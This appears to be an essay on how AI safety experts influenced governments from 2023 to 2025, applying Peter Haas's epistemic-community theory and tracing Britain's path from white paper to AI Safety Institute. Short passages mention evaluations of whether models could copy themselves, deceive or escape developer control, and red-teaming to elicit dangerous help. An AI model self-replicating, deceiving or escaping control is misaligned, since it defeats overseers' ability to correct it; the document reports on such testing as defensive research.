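# AI safety experts' influence on governments, 2023 to 2025

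## What expert influence is and when theory expects it

Government policy on artificial intelligence changed quickly after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write computer code and answer questions on almost any subject. Until then most governments had treated AI as a matter of economic growth, data protection or discrimination. Within a year several were asking whether the most capable general-purpose models, which officials came to call frontier AI, might help people build weapons or escape human control. Researchers who had worried about these risks for years, mostly outside government, began to brief ministers, draft policy and run new public bodies. By early 2025 many of these opportunities had shrunk. A new US president had revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and Britain had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

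Experts can be heard by a government without changing what it does. An expert may work in the prime minister's office and have no effect on policy, while one who has lost access may have already shaped a law that remains in force. The story often told about AI safety experts, that they won influence and then lost it, could therefore be wrong about the gain or the loss. Testing it requires assessing access and influence separately, and a theory of when governments listen to experts helps.

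### Who the catastrophic-risk experts are

The catastrophic-risk experts are researchers and policy specialists concerned mainly with large-scale harm from advanced AI. They worry about misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen, and about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some are eminent computer scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Others are philosophers, biosecurity specialists or policy analysts, and many of the early ones got funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

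AI safety experts do not speak for AI researchers at large. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies to a survey sent to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. One open question asked what single thing worried the respondent most. About 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Even adding the answers about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to only about a tenth, and this may count some people twice, since one answer could fall into up to three categories.

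The figure doesn't measure how many researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, though. A researcher who thinks extinction unlikely but far from negligible, and misinformation certain, would probably write "misinformation". Some of the malicious-use answers may also concern mass-casualty attacks. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and they did so in June and July 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. The survey supports only the modest claim that a minister who hired a catastrophic-risk expert in 2023 was not hiring a typical AI researcher.

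AI ethics scholars are another group, who study harms that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions in hiring and policing, intrusive surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. They and AI safety experts often want the same companies regulated, but many ethics scholars argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. O'Donovan and colleagues lean towards this view, and describe the focus of "AI safety" as long-term and speculative. But in their own data, bias was the main worry of 4.5% of respondents and inequality of 3.8%, so ethics scholars have little claim to speak for the field either.

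### Access, uptake and influence

Access means being heard by, advising or working for decision-makers. Uptake means that an expert's finding, term or proposal appears in an official text, budget or rule. Influence means that a government acted differently than it would have without the experts.

An expert influences a government when the expert's involvement leads it to do something it would not otherwise have done. Suppose the digital minister of an invented country is preparing an AI bill and invites a biosecurity specialist, Dr Lind, to three meetings. Lind argues that developers should have to check, before release, whether their models help with making pathogens. The bill omits this duty, so Lind had access but no uptake. A year later, a new draft includes the duty in Lind's words. But the ministry's files show that the cabinet added it to match the law of a neighbouring country, its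 largest export market, and that a clerk copied Lind's sentence because it was clearer than the neighbour's. This is uptake without influence, because the country would have adopted the same duty without Lind. Lind would have had influence if the cabinet had meant to leave the duty out and reversed itself after Lind showed ministers a model giving usable laboratory advice.

Influence can also leave no text, as when Lind talks the minister out of a bad clause that is never made public. So a count of experts' phrases in official documents can overstate or understate their influence.

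### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The best-known theory of expert influence on governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who had studied how states came to protect the Mediterranean and the ozone layer. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members share:

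1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out what a given policy would do;
3. tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at a set of problems in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

A group must meet all four criteria to be an epistemic community. An interest group has values and aims but need not agree on causes, and a profession may agree on causes without sharing values. Haas proposed that if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. He also noted that an epistemic community can be a small part of a profession, as Keynesians may be within economics. The 3% figure therefore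 does not disqualify the catastrophic-risk experts.

It is less clear whether AI safety experts qualify as an epistemic community. They share values, and most of them want governments to test frontier models and to be able to restrain dangerous ones, although they disagree about whether companies should pause development. Their tests of validity are weaker than those of atmospheric chemists, who could measure ozone. In 2023 nobody could measure a loss of control that had not happened, and researchers disagreed about how much a laboratory test on one model reveals about its successors. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) sensibly avoids the yes-or-no question by treating such communities as stronger or weaker according to how cohesive they are. She looks at how members select and train one another, how often they meet, and how far they share professional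 norms and a common culture.

Haas's causal chain has three links: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It begins when decision makers face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate. They lack an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it. Experts supply that account, but it is an interpretation that reflects their worldview. By explaining which options would fail, they narrow politicians' choices. Finally, experts take posts in ministries, agencies and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can become routine.

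Leaders do not always notice how little they understand, and Haas wrote that "it often takes a crisis or shock to overcome institutional inertia and habit". A shock here is an event that shows decision makers the limits of their understanding, after which they look for advice. Haas gave two reasons for thinking that shocks favour experts. First, leaders find it hard to tell during a shock who their allies will be or which course will keep them in power, so the usual political calculations give little guidance. Second, established procedures may stop working, which leaves room for new ones.

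He added that experts can cause the shock themselves, by publishing something that alarms the press and the public. ChatGPT was a company's product, but some of the warnings that followed it in 2023 came from the catastrophic-risk experts. Where experts helped raise the alarm that they were then invited to explain, they partly caused the shock, so one cannot treat it as an outside cause of their influence.

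### Deference or convenience

Haas reported that the contributors to his special issue drew on two schools of thought that differ on what leaders do with advice. Those who used organisation theory assumed that decision makers look for information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Those who used the political literature assumed that leaders defer only to advice that helps them pursue goals they already have and widen their coalitions.

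On the political reading, experts are useful to leaders for reasons that have little to do with whether their advice is right. They can lend legitimacy to a policy the leader has already chosen, or work out its details. If the policy goes badly, the leader can cite their advice to spread the blame. A leader may also cite uncertain statistics to justify waiting, so that the problem falls to a successor.

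The two views are hard to separate. Haas allowed that even a self-interested leader will defer to experts when he doesn't know which course serves his political interest. He also thought that experts whom a government calls in for political reasons sometimes impose their own views and move policy in a direction nobody had planned. To distinguish the two views, we need cases where following good advice would hurt a government politically. A government that funds a testing institute when it already wants to look like a leader in AI is doing what both views predict. A government that delays a popular product or offends a large investor on experts' advice is much better evidence of deference.

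Haas recognized that politics limits experts' influence. He reported that studies of American science policy had found that scientists had at best slight and short-lived influence. He also wrote that where evidence is ambiguous and experts form competing factions, governments have tended to settle issues more on political than on technical merits. AI in 2023 fitted that description rather well.

### When experts persuade

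Two decades of case studies followed Haas's essay. Cross compiled their findings into a table of conditions under which an epistemic community is more likely to persuade. The table builds on an earlier summary by the political scientist Anthony Zito.

| Aspect | Experts are more likely to persuade when |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | the issue is new or complex and people perceive a crisis; or it is politically salient and stays uncertain; or decision makers are unhappy with past policy |
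| Political opening | they can reach all the top decision makers they need; they anticipate what other actors want and will do |
| Phase of policy | they try to shape the terms of the first debate and not the decision itself; they work on the technical stage and not on broad political beliefs |
| Coalitions | rival networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims; the experts have high professional norms and status |
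| Policy field | respected quantitative data exist; the issue concerns natural and not social systems; the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions |

Early 2023 met the conditions in the first row very well. The problem was the last row, because catastrophic-risk experts had few quantitative data that outsiders respected, their subject was partly a social system (companies racing one another), and their goals suited a security ministry better than an industry ministry. Zito, who studied acid rain policy, concluded that experts in the European Union do best early, when existing policy is unclear, the cost of change is unknown and a crisis has unsettled decision makers. Experts can bring ideas into the Union's policy process at many points, but others can block them at those same points.

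Cross herself doubts the claim in the first row. She argues that uncertainty is the normal state of international affairs, and that more of it does not necessarily give experts more impact. A crisis gives experts access, in the sense used above, because governments are more likely to call them in, but it does not necessarily make them more likely to succeed. She adds that experts may need to have established their reputations before a crisis to be consulted during it.

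Another critic, the political scientist David Toke, goes further. In *Epistemic Communities*, a 2000 reply to Toke, Dunlop summarizes his complaint that Haas credits experts with too much influence over how decision makers see their interests, at the expense of interest groups and social movements. According to Cross, Toke also held that governments may be better than experts at dealing with uncertainty. In *Epistemic communities*, Dunlop accepts that the framework handles real politics poorly, but she blames a lack of theoretical refinement and rigorous testing, whereas Toke blamed a positivist dogma.

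Ronald Krebs, whose objections Cross also reports, thinks the theory assumes too readily that experts have access to policymakers and good motives, since they may be pursuing careers or reflecting their own country's strategic interests. He thinks they can influence technical details, such as the effects of pollution, but have very little influence over the basic questions of international politics. If his argument holds for AI, experts would design model tests, but politicians would decide whether to race with China.

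Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, used negotiation theory to argue that analysts treat cooperation as something that either happens or does not, and so neglect who gets what. In Cross's account of his argument and Dunlop's, experts need a political coalition and end up bargaining like everyone else. I find this objection the hardest to set aside because it changes what counts as evidence for the theory. If experts prevail because the security services wanted the same thing, they may have influence, but the authority of their knowledge does not explain it.

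### How long influence lasts

Haas tied how long experts' influence lasts to their bureaucratic power. Experts who consolidate power inside national administrations and international secretariats can institutionalise their influence, and once in place, a group tends to persist until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice. Advisers without posts, budgets or legal duties have no comparable way to keep their influence when the minister turns to other issues.

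Experts can also lose influence because they have succeeded in persuading governments. *Ideas, interests, and institutionalization* (Drake and Nicolaïdis, 1992) studies how trade in services, such as banking and telecommunications, entered world trade talks in the 1980s. At first most governments did not understand the issue, and their existing interests seemed to conflict with liberalisation. A community of services experts convinced them that these transactions were a form of trade and that liberalising them could benefit rich and poor countries alike. Once governments understood their interests and domestic constituencies had mobilised, power and bargaining shaped governments' choices more than the experts did.

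Experts' access may therefore fall because governments have absorbed their advice, in which case the policy should survive their departure, or because opponents have pushed them out, in which case the policy should weaken too. Cross argues that a decline is not inevitable, because a cohesive community can last and turn to new issues as they arise.

### How to show influence

Haas called the research techniques straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the members of the community, uses early publications, testimony and speeches to establish what they believed, and traces what they did and whom they reached. The harder part is then to find credible alternatives that their influence ruled out and to test other explanations for what the government did.

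Political scientists call the step-by-step part process tracing, which means following a decision through drafts, meetings and dates to see whether events happened in the order the claimed cause requires. In the invented case, a cabinet minute on the neighbour's law, dated before Lind's demonstration, would refute the claim that Lind brought about the duty. Interviews help, but experts have reasons to exaggerate their part in a success, and critics who want to show that a small network captured the state have reasons to exaggerate it too.

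The other main tool is comparison. Haas recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and looking at the periods before, during and after its activity. This comparison is imperfect for AI because the same experts, companies and summits reached several governments at once, so Britain and France are not independent cases. Different responses to the same shock can still show that the shock alone did not determine the outcome.

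Both methods rely on a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what the government would have done without the experts. Nobody can observe this, but the account is more believable when it rests on concrete evidence, such as an earlier draft, a rival proposal that nearly passed or the conduct of a similar government that took different advice.

### Predictions for 2023 to 2025

Taken together, these arguments yield predictions that the record could contradict:

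1. **Shock and access.** Catastrophic-risk experts gain access in the months after ChatGPT's release, above all where governments had no settled policy on general-purpose models. Access that had already been growing at the same pace would count against this.
2. **Deference.** If organisation theory is right, governments follow credible advice even when it costs them money, growth or the goodwill of companies.
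3. **Convenience.** If the political literature is right, governments take up the advice that serves ends they already had, and drop it when those ends or the people in office change.
4. **Early and technical influence.** Experts shape definitions, tests and the first framing of the problem more than final decisions on what companies may do.
5. **Rivals.** Experts achieve less where there is strong counter-expertise, meaning a rival group of recognised experts whose advice supports the contrary policy.
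6. **Bureaucratic power.** Influence outlasts political attention where experts obtained staff, budgets and legal mandates, and fades where they only advised.
7. **Success or displacement.** Where access falls because governments have been persuaded, the policies stay in force. Where it falls because opponents have won, the policies go as well.
8. **Consultation without influence.** If Cross is right, a shock reliably increases consultation, while influence depends more on the experts' cohesion and prior standing than on how uncertain leaders are.

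### Timeline

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches its AI Safety Institute (AISI).
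- **13 March 2024:** France's AI commission delivers its report to President Macron.
- **18 July 2024:** The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopts a reform decision that calls for a system of AI safety oversight.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the United States and Britain decline to sign its declaration.
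- **14 February 2025:** Britain renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June 2025:** The US Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **2 August 2025:** The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.

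## The ChatGPT shock and the networks ready to use it

ChatGPT had done very little damage by the time governments started asking for advice about it. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* mentions AI failures that became public around then, including data leaks, offensive content, misinformation, bias, and a chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Incidents like these embarrass a company, but governments do not normally set up new institutes in response.

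An event can be a shock in Haas's sense without hurting anyone, though, if it exposes what leaders do not understand. Following the political scientist Alexander George, Haas distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Leaders may lack information about the present situation, or they may lack the general knowledge to predict the results of different choices. Officials had both problems after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. The company kept the model's size and training data secret, so outsiders knew little about what it had built. No one could confidently predict what the next model would be able to do, or what a rule on such models would achieve.

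### Comparison with the ozone hole

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chemists had suspected since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, were destroying it. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. The New Statesman (2012) concluded that science is not enough and that "you need a disaster".

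That is too strong, because governments had already signed a framework treaty on ozone, the Vienna Convention, two months before the report appeared. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that without the discovery the protocol would have come five to ten years later. UKRI funds the British Antarctic Survey and so has an interest in a high estimate, but even on this one the protocol would still have come. The hole also helped experts who were already at work. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas's own study of the case, gave a primary role to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers, who gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write policy.

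The ozone hole was itself the harm scientists feared, and satellite readings independently confirmed it. ChatGPT was evidence of fast progress in AI, but inferring a future harm from that progress took several disputed steps. Anyone could see that the chatbot wrote fluent prose, but a minister could not learn from trying it whether its successors would escape control.

The ozone hole and ChatGPT both surprised experts too. No atmospheric model had predicted such a steep loss of ozone, and the investigators at first suspected that their instruments were faulty. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the AI safety community, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that ChatGPT's performance made sceptics on the fringes of that community suddenly very concerned. Scientific disagreement did not prevent action on ozone. The New Statesman recounts that in 1992, five years after the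 Montreal Protocol, a Brazilian meteorologist was still telling a scientific forum that the whole theory was a sham.

So ChatGPT qualifies as a shock, but a less specific one than the ozone hole. The hole drew attention to one problem and one group of experts, while ChatGPT gave an opening to anyone with a view on AI, including privacy lawyers, trade unions, publishers and teachers. Someone still had to persuade governments that the important question was the risk of catastrophe.

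### Four warnings in spring 2023

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Bengio signed it, Bengio on 29 March according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By August 2026 the institute had counted 31,810 signatures. The institute had a following before the letter. Its newsletter of 31 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), reported more than 25,000 subscribers and also discussed the petitions that atomic scientists wrote in 1945.

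No government imposed a pause. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judges that the letter drew headlines and did nothing to slow AI. That is fair if one measures the letter by its main demand. But on 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered it publicly. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements, promised rules for very powerful AI within the Act, and asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to call a world summit. Their reply shows that legislators had read the letter and thought it worth answering, but it isn't evidence that the letter produced the rules, because EU governments had already put general-purpose AI into their draft of the Act in 2022.

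Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May, in an interview with the *New York Times*. Nobody organised it as the institute had organised its letter. Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. It is hard to tie any official act to his resignation. The White House received the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, but such a meeting usually takes more than three days to arrange.

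On 16 May a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models who had signed the pause letter. Altman proposed a new agency to license models above some level of capability. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Such unhappiness with past policy is one of Cross's conditions for persuasion.

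One exchange suggests how little the idea of extinction had registered. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and added that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied about jobs. The hearing mainly gave companies access to the subcommittee. The catastrophic-risk experts gained access ten weeks later, when it heard Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for the most advanced models, but Congress did not enact it.

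The last of the four warnings came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff count the chief executives of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors among the signatories. The sentence was easier to sign than the pause letter because it contained no specific demands, and it was also easier for politicians to repeat. Von der Leyen read it out in her State of the Union address that September. By then Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was planning a summit on AI safety.

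### Experts who help to make the shock

Haas's examples of shocks that experts cause were scientific advances and reports, and the Antarctic measurements were a finding of this kind. The pause letter and the extinction statement revealed that famous people were worried, but contained no new finding. This could still inform a minister who had assumed that only cranks talked about extinction, but only people who agree with a statement sign it, so a list of signatures is weak evidence of how common their view is. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers would have given a minister a rather different impression.

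AI safety experts played a part in the shock before the letters. Campos and Schiff report that Amodei and Paul Christiano, two researchers worried about advanced AI, attended the dinner at which OpenAI began, and that each later led its safety team. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. ChatGPT followed instructions so well because it was trained using people's ratings of a model's answers, a method that grew partly out of safety research by Christiano and Amodei.

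People in the movement still argue about the grant. Critics think it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly later, and that the grant bought a say in how the company treated safety. I think the defenders are probably right about the money, since OpenAI had rich backers from the start, but people with Christiano's and Amodei's skills were harder to replace than the $30 million.

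Some of the people governments consulted in 2023 had therefore contributed to the technology. Their influence may have begun in companies rather than ministries, and earlier than Haas's sequence suggests.

### The network before ChatGPT

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, was originally meant to speed up the development of human-level AI, but in 2005 its focus shifted to the dangers. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought concern about these dangers to a wider public. Campos and Schiff note that both institutes were commonly criticised because only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. The criticism matters because Haas's definition requires recognised expertise. Hinton and Bengio could provide the recognition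 that the early institutes lacked.

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Musk gave the institute $10 million. In January 2017 a conference at Asilomar, California, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Open Philanthropy started its programme on AI risk in 2016 and, by Campos and Schiff's count, had given out $330 million by 2023. It paid for fellowships, internships, conferences, academic research and new organisations. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a nascent research community with no independent conference.

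*Activism by the AI Community* also reports that the AI community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies before 2020. That community includes people who worked on ethics, bias and trustworthy design. The figure therefore shows that governments already consulted AI researchers, but it is little evidence of whether they listened to those who feared catastrophe. It would count against the prediction that ChatGPT gave catastrophic-risk experts access if the contributions had come from those experts.

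The fullest description of how the network grew is an ethnography by Ahmed and four colleagues, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Field-building is the movement's own term. EA Forum's *Field-building* defines it as influencing or creating fields of research or advocacy, through advocacy, new organisations or funding for people. Ahmed and her colleagues studied four ways in which the community did this:

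- **Forums and career advice.** Members posted research on websites where others built on it quickly, without peer review. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, ran a job board that listed posts at AI companies and later in the British government.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimated when AI would reach certain abilities and how likely disaster was.
- **Safety research.** Members wrote papers on how to keep AI systems in line with human values, and learned from one another what counted as a good problem.
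- **Prize competitions.** Donors offered money for answers to questions that they had chosen, which drew newcomers towards those questions.

A student could read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find a fellowship through the forums, train with an experienced mentor, and take a job at a company or a think tank without leaving the network. In Washington, donors were already paying for fellows to work in government offices.

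The forecasts fit Haas's theory badly. He wrote that the information leaders need from experts is not guesses about the probability of discrete events. A 10% chance of catastrophe by some date may be a reasonable estimate, but a minister can't tell from it what to do. Research on how models fail comes closer to the causal account Haas had in mind.

The network depended heavily on a few donors. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fund's staff resigned and told entrants to try Open Philanthropy's contest instead. When ChatGPT came out, the network had just lost a large donor and much of its reputation, and it coped because another donor remained.

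In its summary of the ethnography, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) links the community's influence to its close networks and shared jargon, and warns of a monoculture. Cross expects such cohesion to make experts persuasive, because they can give a government one clear message. But if members mostly learn from, fund and cite one another, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly warns that by working outside universities, these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

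### The same shock without the network

Some regulators responded to ChatGPT early and for reasons other than extinction risk, which gives some idea of what governments would have done without AI safety experts. At the end of March 2023, the same week the pause letter made headlines, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected to a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later. In April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that dealt largely with content.

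This evidence is limited, because Italy's data protection authority can only enforce data protection law, and its actions don't show what the prime minister would have thought about superintelligence. Still, a government falls back on its existing offices and powers when nobody offers it a different account of the problem. Without the network, governments would probably have treated ChatGPT mainly as a matter of privacy, misinformation, copyright and jobs.

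Ahmed puts more weight on money, telling Overthink that the community's ideas would not have reached the public so quickly without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. Yet in the same interview she called ChatGPT's release the main thing that happened. The timing supports the second remark, because Open Philanthropy had been spending on AI risk since 2016, but few ministers spoke of extinction before 2023.

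Some warnings would have come without these networks. Hinton had made his career in universities and at Google, and he changed his mind because of recent progress in AI, not because of a grant or a fellowship. Journalists would have reported his resignation whether or not the Future of Life Institute existed. But officials could not learn from one eminent man's fears which tests to run or whom to hire. The organisers of the two public statements gathered many such fears into texts that officials could answer or quote, and the institute published policy recommendations alongside its letter.

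In early 2023 the network had people, money and a definition of the problem, but it had yet to write much of its policy programme. Before ChatGPT it had worked mostly on technical research, and Campos and Schiff describe its turn to policy as a result of the shock. Funders then rapidly increased their grants for governance, and demand for the field's few experts surged.

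## Access to the centre of government: Britain from the taskforce to the renamed institute

Experts on catastrophic AI risk came closer to the head of government in Britain than in any other country. On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper on AI in which it proposed no new law and asked existing regulators to apply a few general principles in their own fields. It mentioned existential risk only briefly, as high impact but low probability. By November, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, was hosting a world summit on the dangers of frontier AI, and researchers who had spent years studying how humans could lose control of AI were working for his government.

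### From the white paper to the taskforce

The government committed £100 million to an AI taskforce before it decided to spend the money on safety. It announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with that funding, in April, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The taskforce's original job was mainly to give Britain some capability of its own in foundation models, which are large models, like the one behind ChatGPT, on which companies build many products.

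Hardly anyone in the government could have judged the risk. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and, as late as June, one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate in April to advise the technology secretary. Haas expected leaders to seek advice once something made them notice this kind of ignorance.

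On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that they first discussed economic opportunities, then Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed what was evidently the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. That statement came out six days after the meeting, so Sunak may have heard about it early, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued on the day of the meeting, confirms that the risks they discussed included "existential threats".

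According to TIME, Sunak also got each company to agree to let the taskforce test its models before release. He announced the deal at a London technology conference in June, saying that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". The advisers he had heard from in May ran companies, but Amodei had been a safety researcher and Hassabis had long taken the risks seriously, so the meeting cannot be clearly credited to either the catastrophic-risk experts or industry.

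That June, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor rather than an academic, became the taskforce's chair. In April he had written a widely read essay in the *Financial Times* warning that a race to "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Under him, the taskforce focused on testing American companies' models for dangers.

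On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth named seven members of its advisory board. They were Bengio; Christiano; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; the deputy national security adviser; the chief scientific adviser for national security; a senior doctor; and Matt Clifford, an investor who was preparing the summit for Sunak. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, who worked on alignment at Cambridge, helped to plan the research. The director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office.

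The taskforce also took on outside partners, including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. By the end of October, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

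These researchers had access to the prime minister but did not get full access to the models. The companies had promised "early or priority access", and nobody had settled what that meant. TIME reports that officials asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them examine it from the inside. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then have wanted it too. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their planned tests by putting questions to the model, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

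The two sides then compromised. The companies would keep no logs of the government's tests, so they could not adjust a model to pass, and the testers would not type in classified information. To learn whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, testers could ask for the same laboratory advice about a harmless one. The arrangement worked, but it was an early sign that the government would not press the companies for something they valued highly.

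### What the Bletchley summit decided

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave the summit's subject as the risks from frontier AI, "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". The government had encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

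The guests came from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety attended, but so did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study harms that AI already causes. Sunak also invited China, although his predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him not to.

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness. They promised to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The Declaration did not oblige any country to restrict a model or any company to submit one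 for testing, so Rachovitsa is right to call it a political commitment in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*.

The governments also commissioned a review of the science, which Bengio chaired. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) says that 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations; China was not one of the countries.

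At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into a lasting body, AISI, and Hogarth stayed as chair. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explains how it tests a model:

- **Automated questions.** Software puts hundreds of questions to the model, which gives a quick estimate of what it knows.
- **Red-teaming.** Specialists in a threat, such as cyber-attacks, work through realistic scenarios with the model and try to get dangerous help from it.
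- **Uplift studies.** Ordinary users, such as novices or students, attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much better they do because of it.

None of these methods can show that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies. AISI tested 16 models in its first year. It often kept the results private for security and intellectual property reasons, and did not reveal whether companies had acted on them. Outsiders therefore had little way to tell whether the tests had made any model safer.

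### What Sunak wanted anyway

Sunak would probably have held an AI summit even without the catastrophic-risk experts. The joint statement of 24 May already described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on AI. The European Union was about to pass a comprehensive AI law and America had the big AI companies, so Britain needed a subject of its own. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, more or less admitted this. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh quotes her argument that in all the world's discussions of AI "there hasn't been in-depth work… solely on the Frontier".

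The experts' influence is easier to see in what the summit discussed and the taskforce tested. Even without the experts, a British government with £100 million, a wish to lead and a strong intelligence service might well have tested whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons, since its security agencies already worried about both. Those agencies had much less reason to test whether a model could copy itself or escape its developers' control. That idea came from people like Christiano, and between March and November it went from four words in a white paper to a topic for ministers from 28 countries. This is the best evidence of influence in the British case, though the influence was on the agenda and the tests, where Cross's conditions would lead us to expect it.

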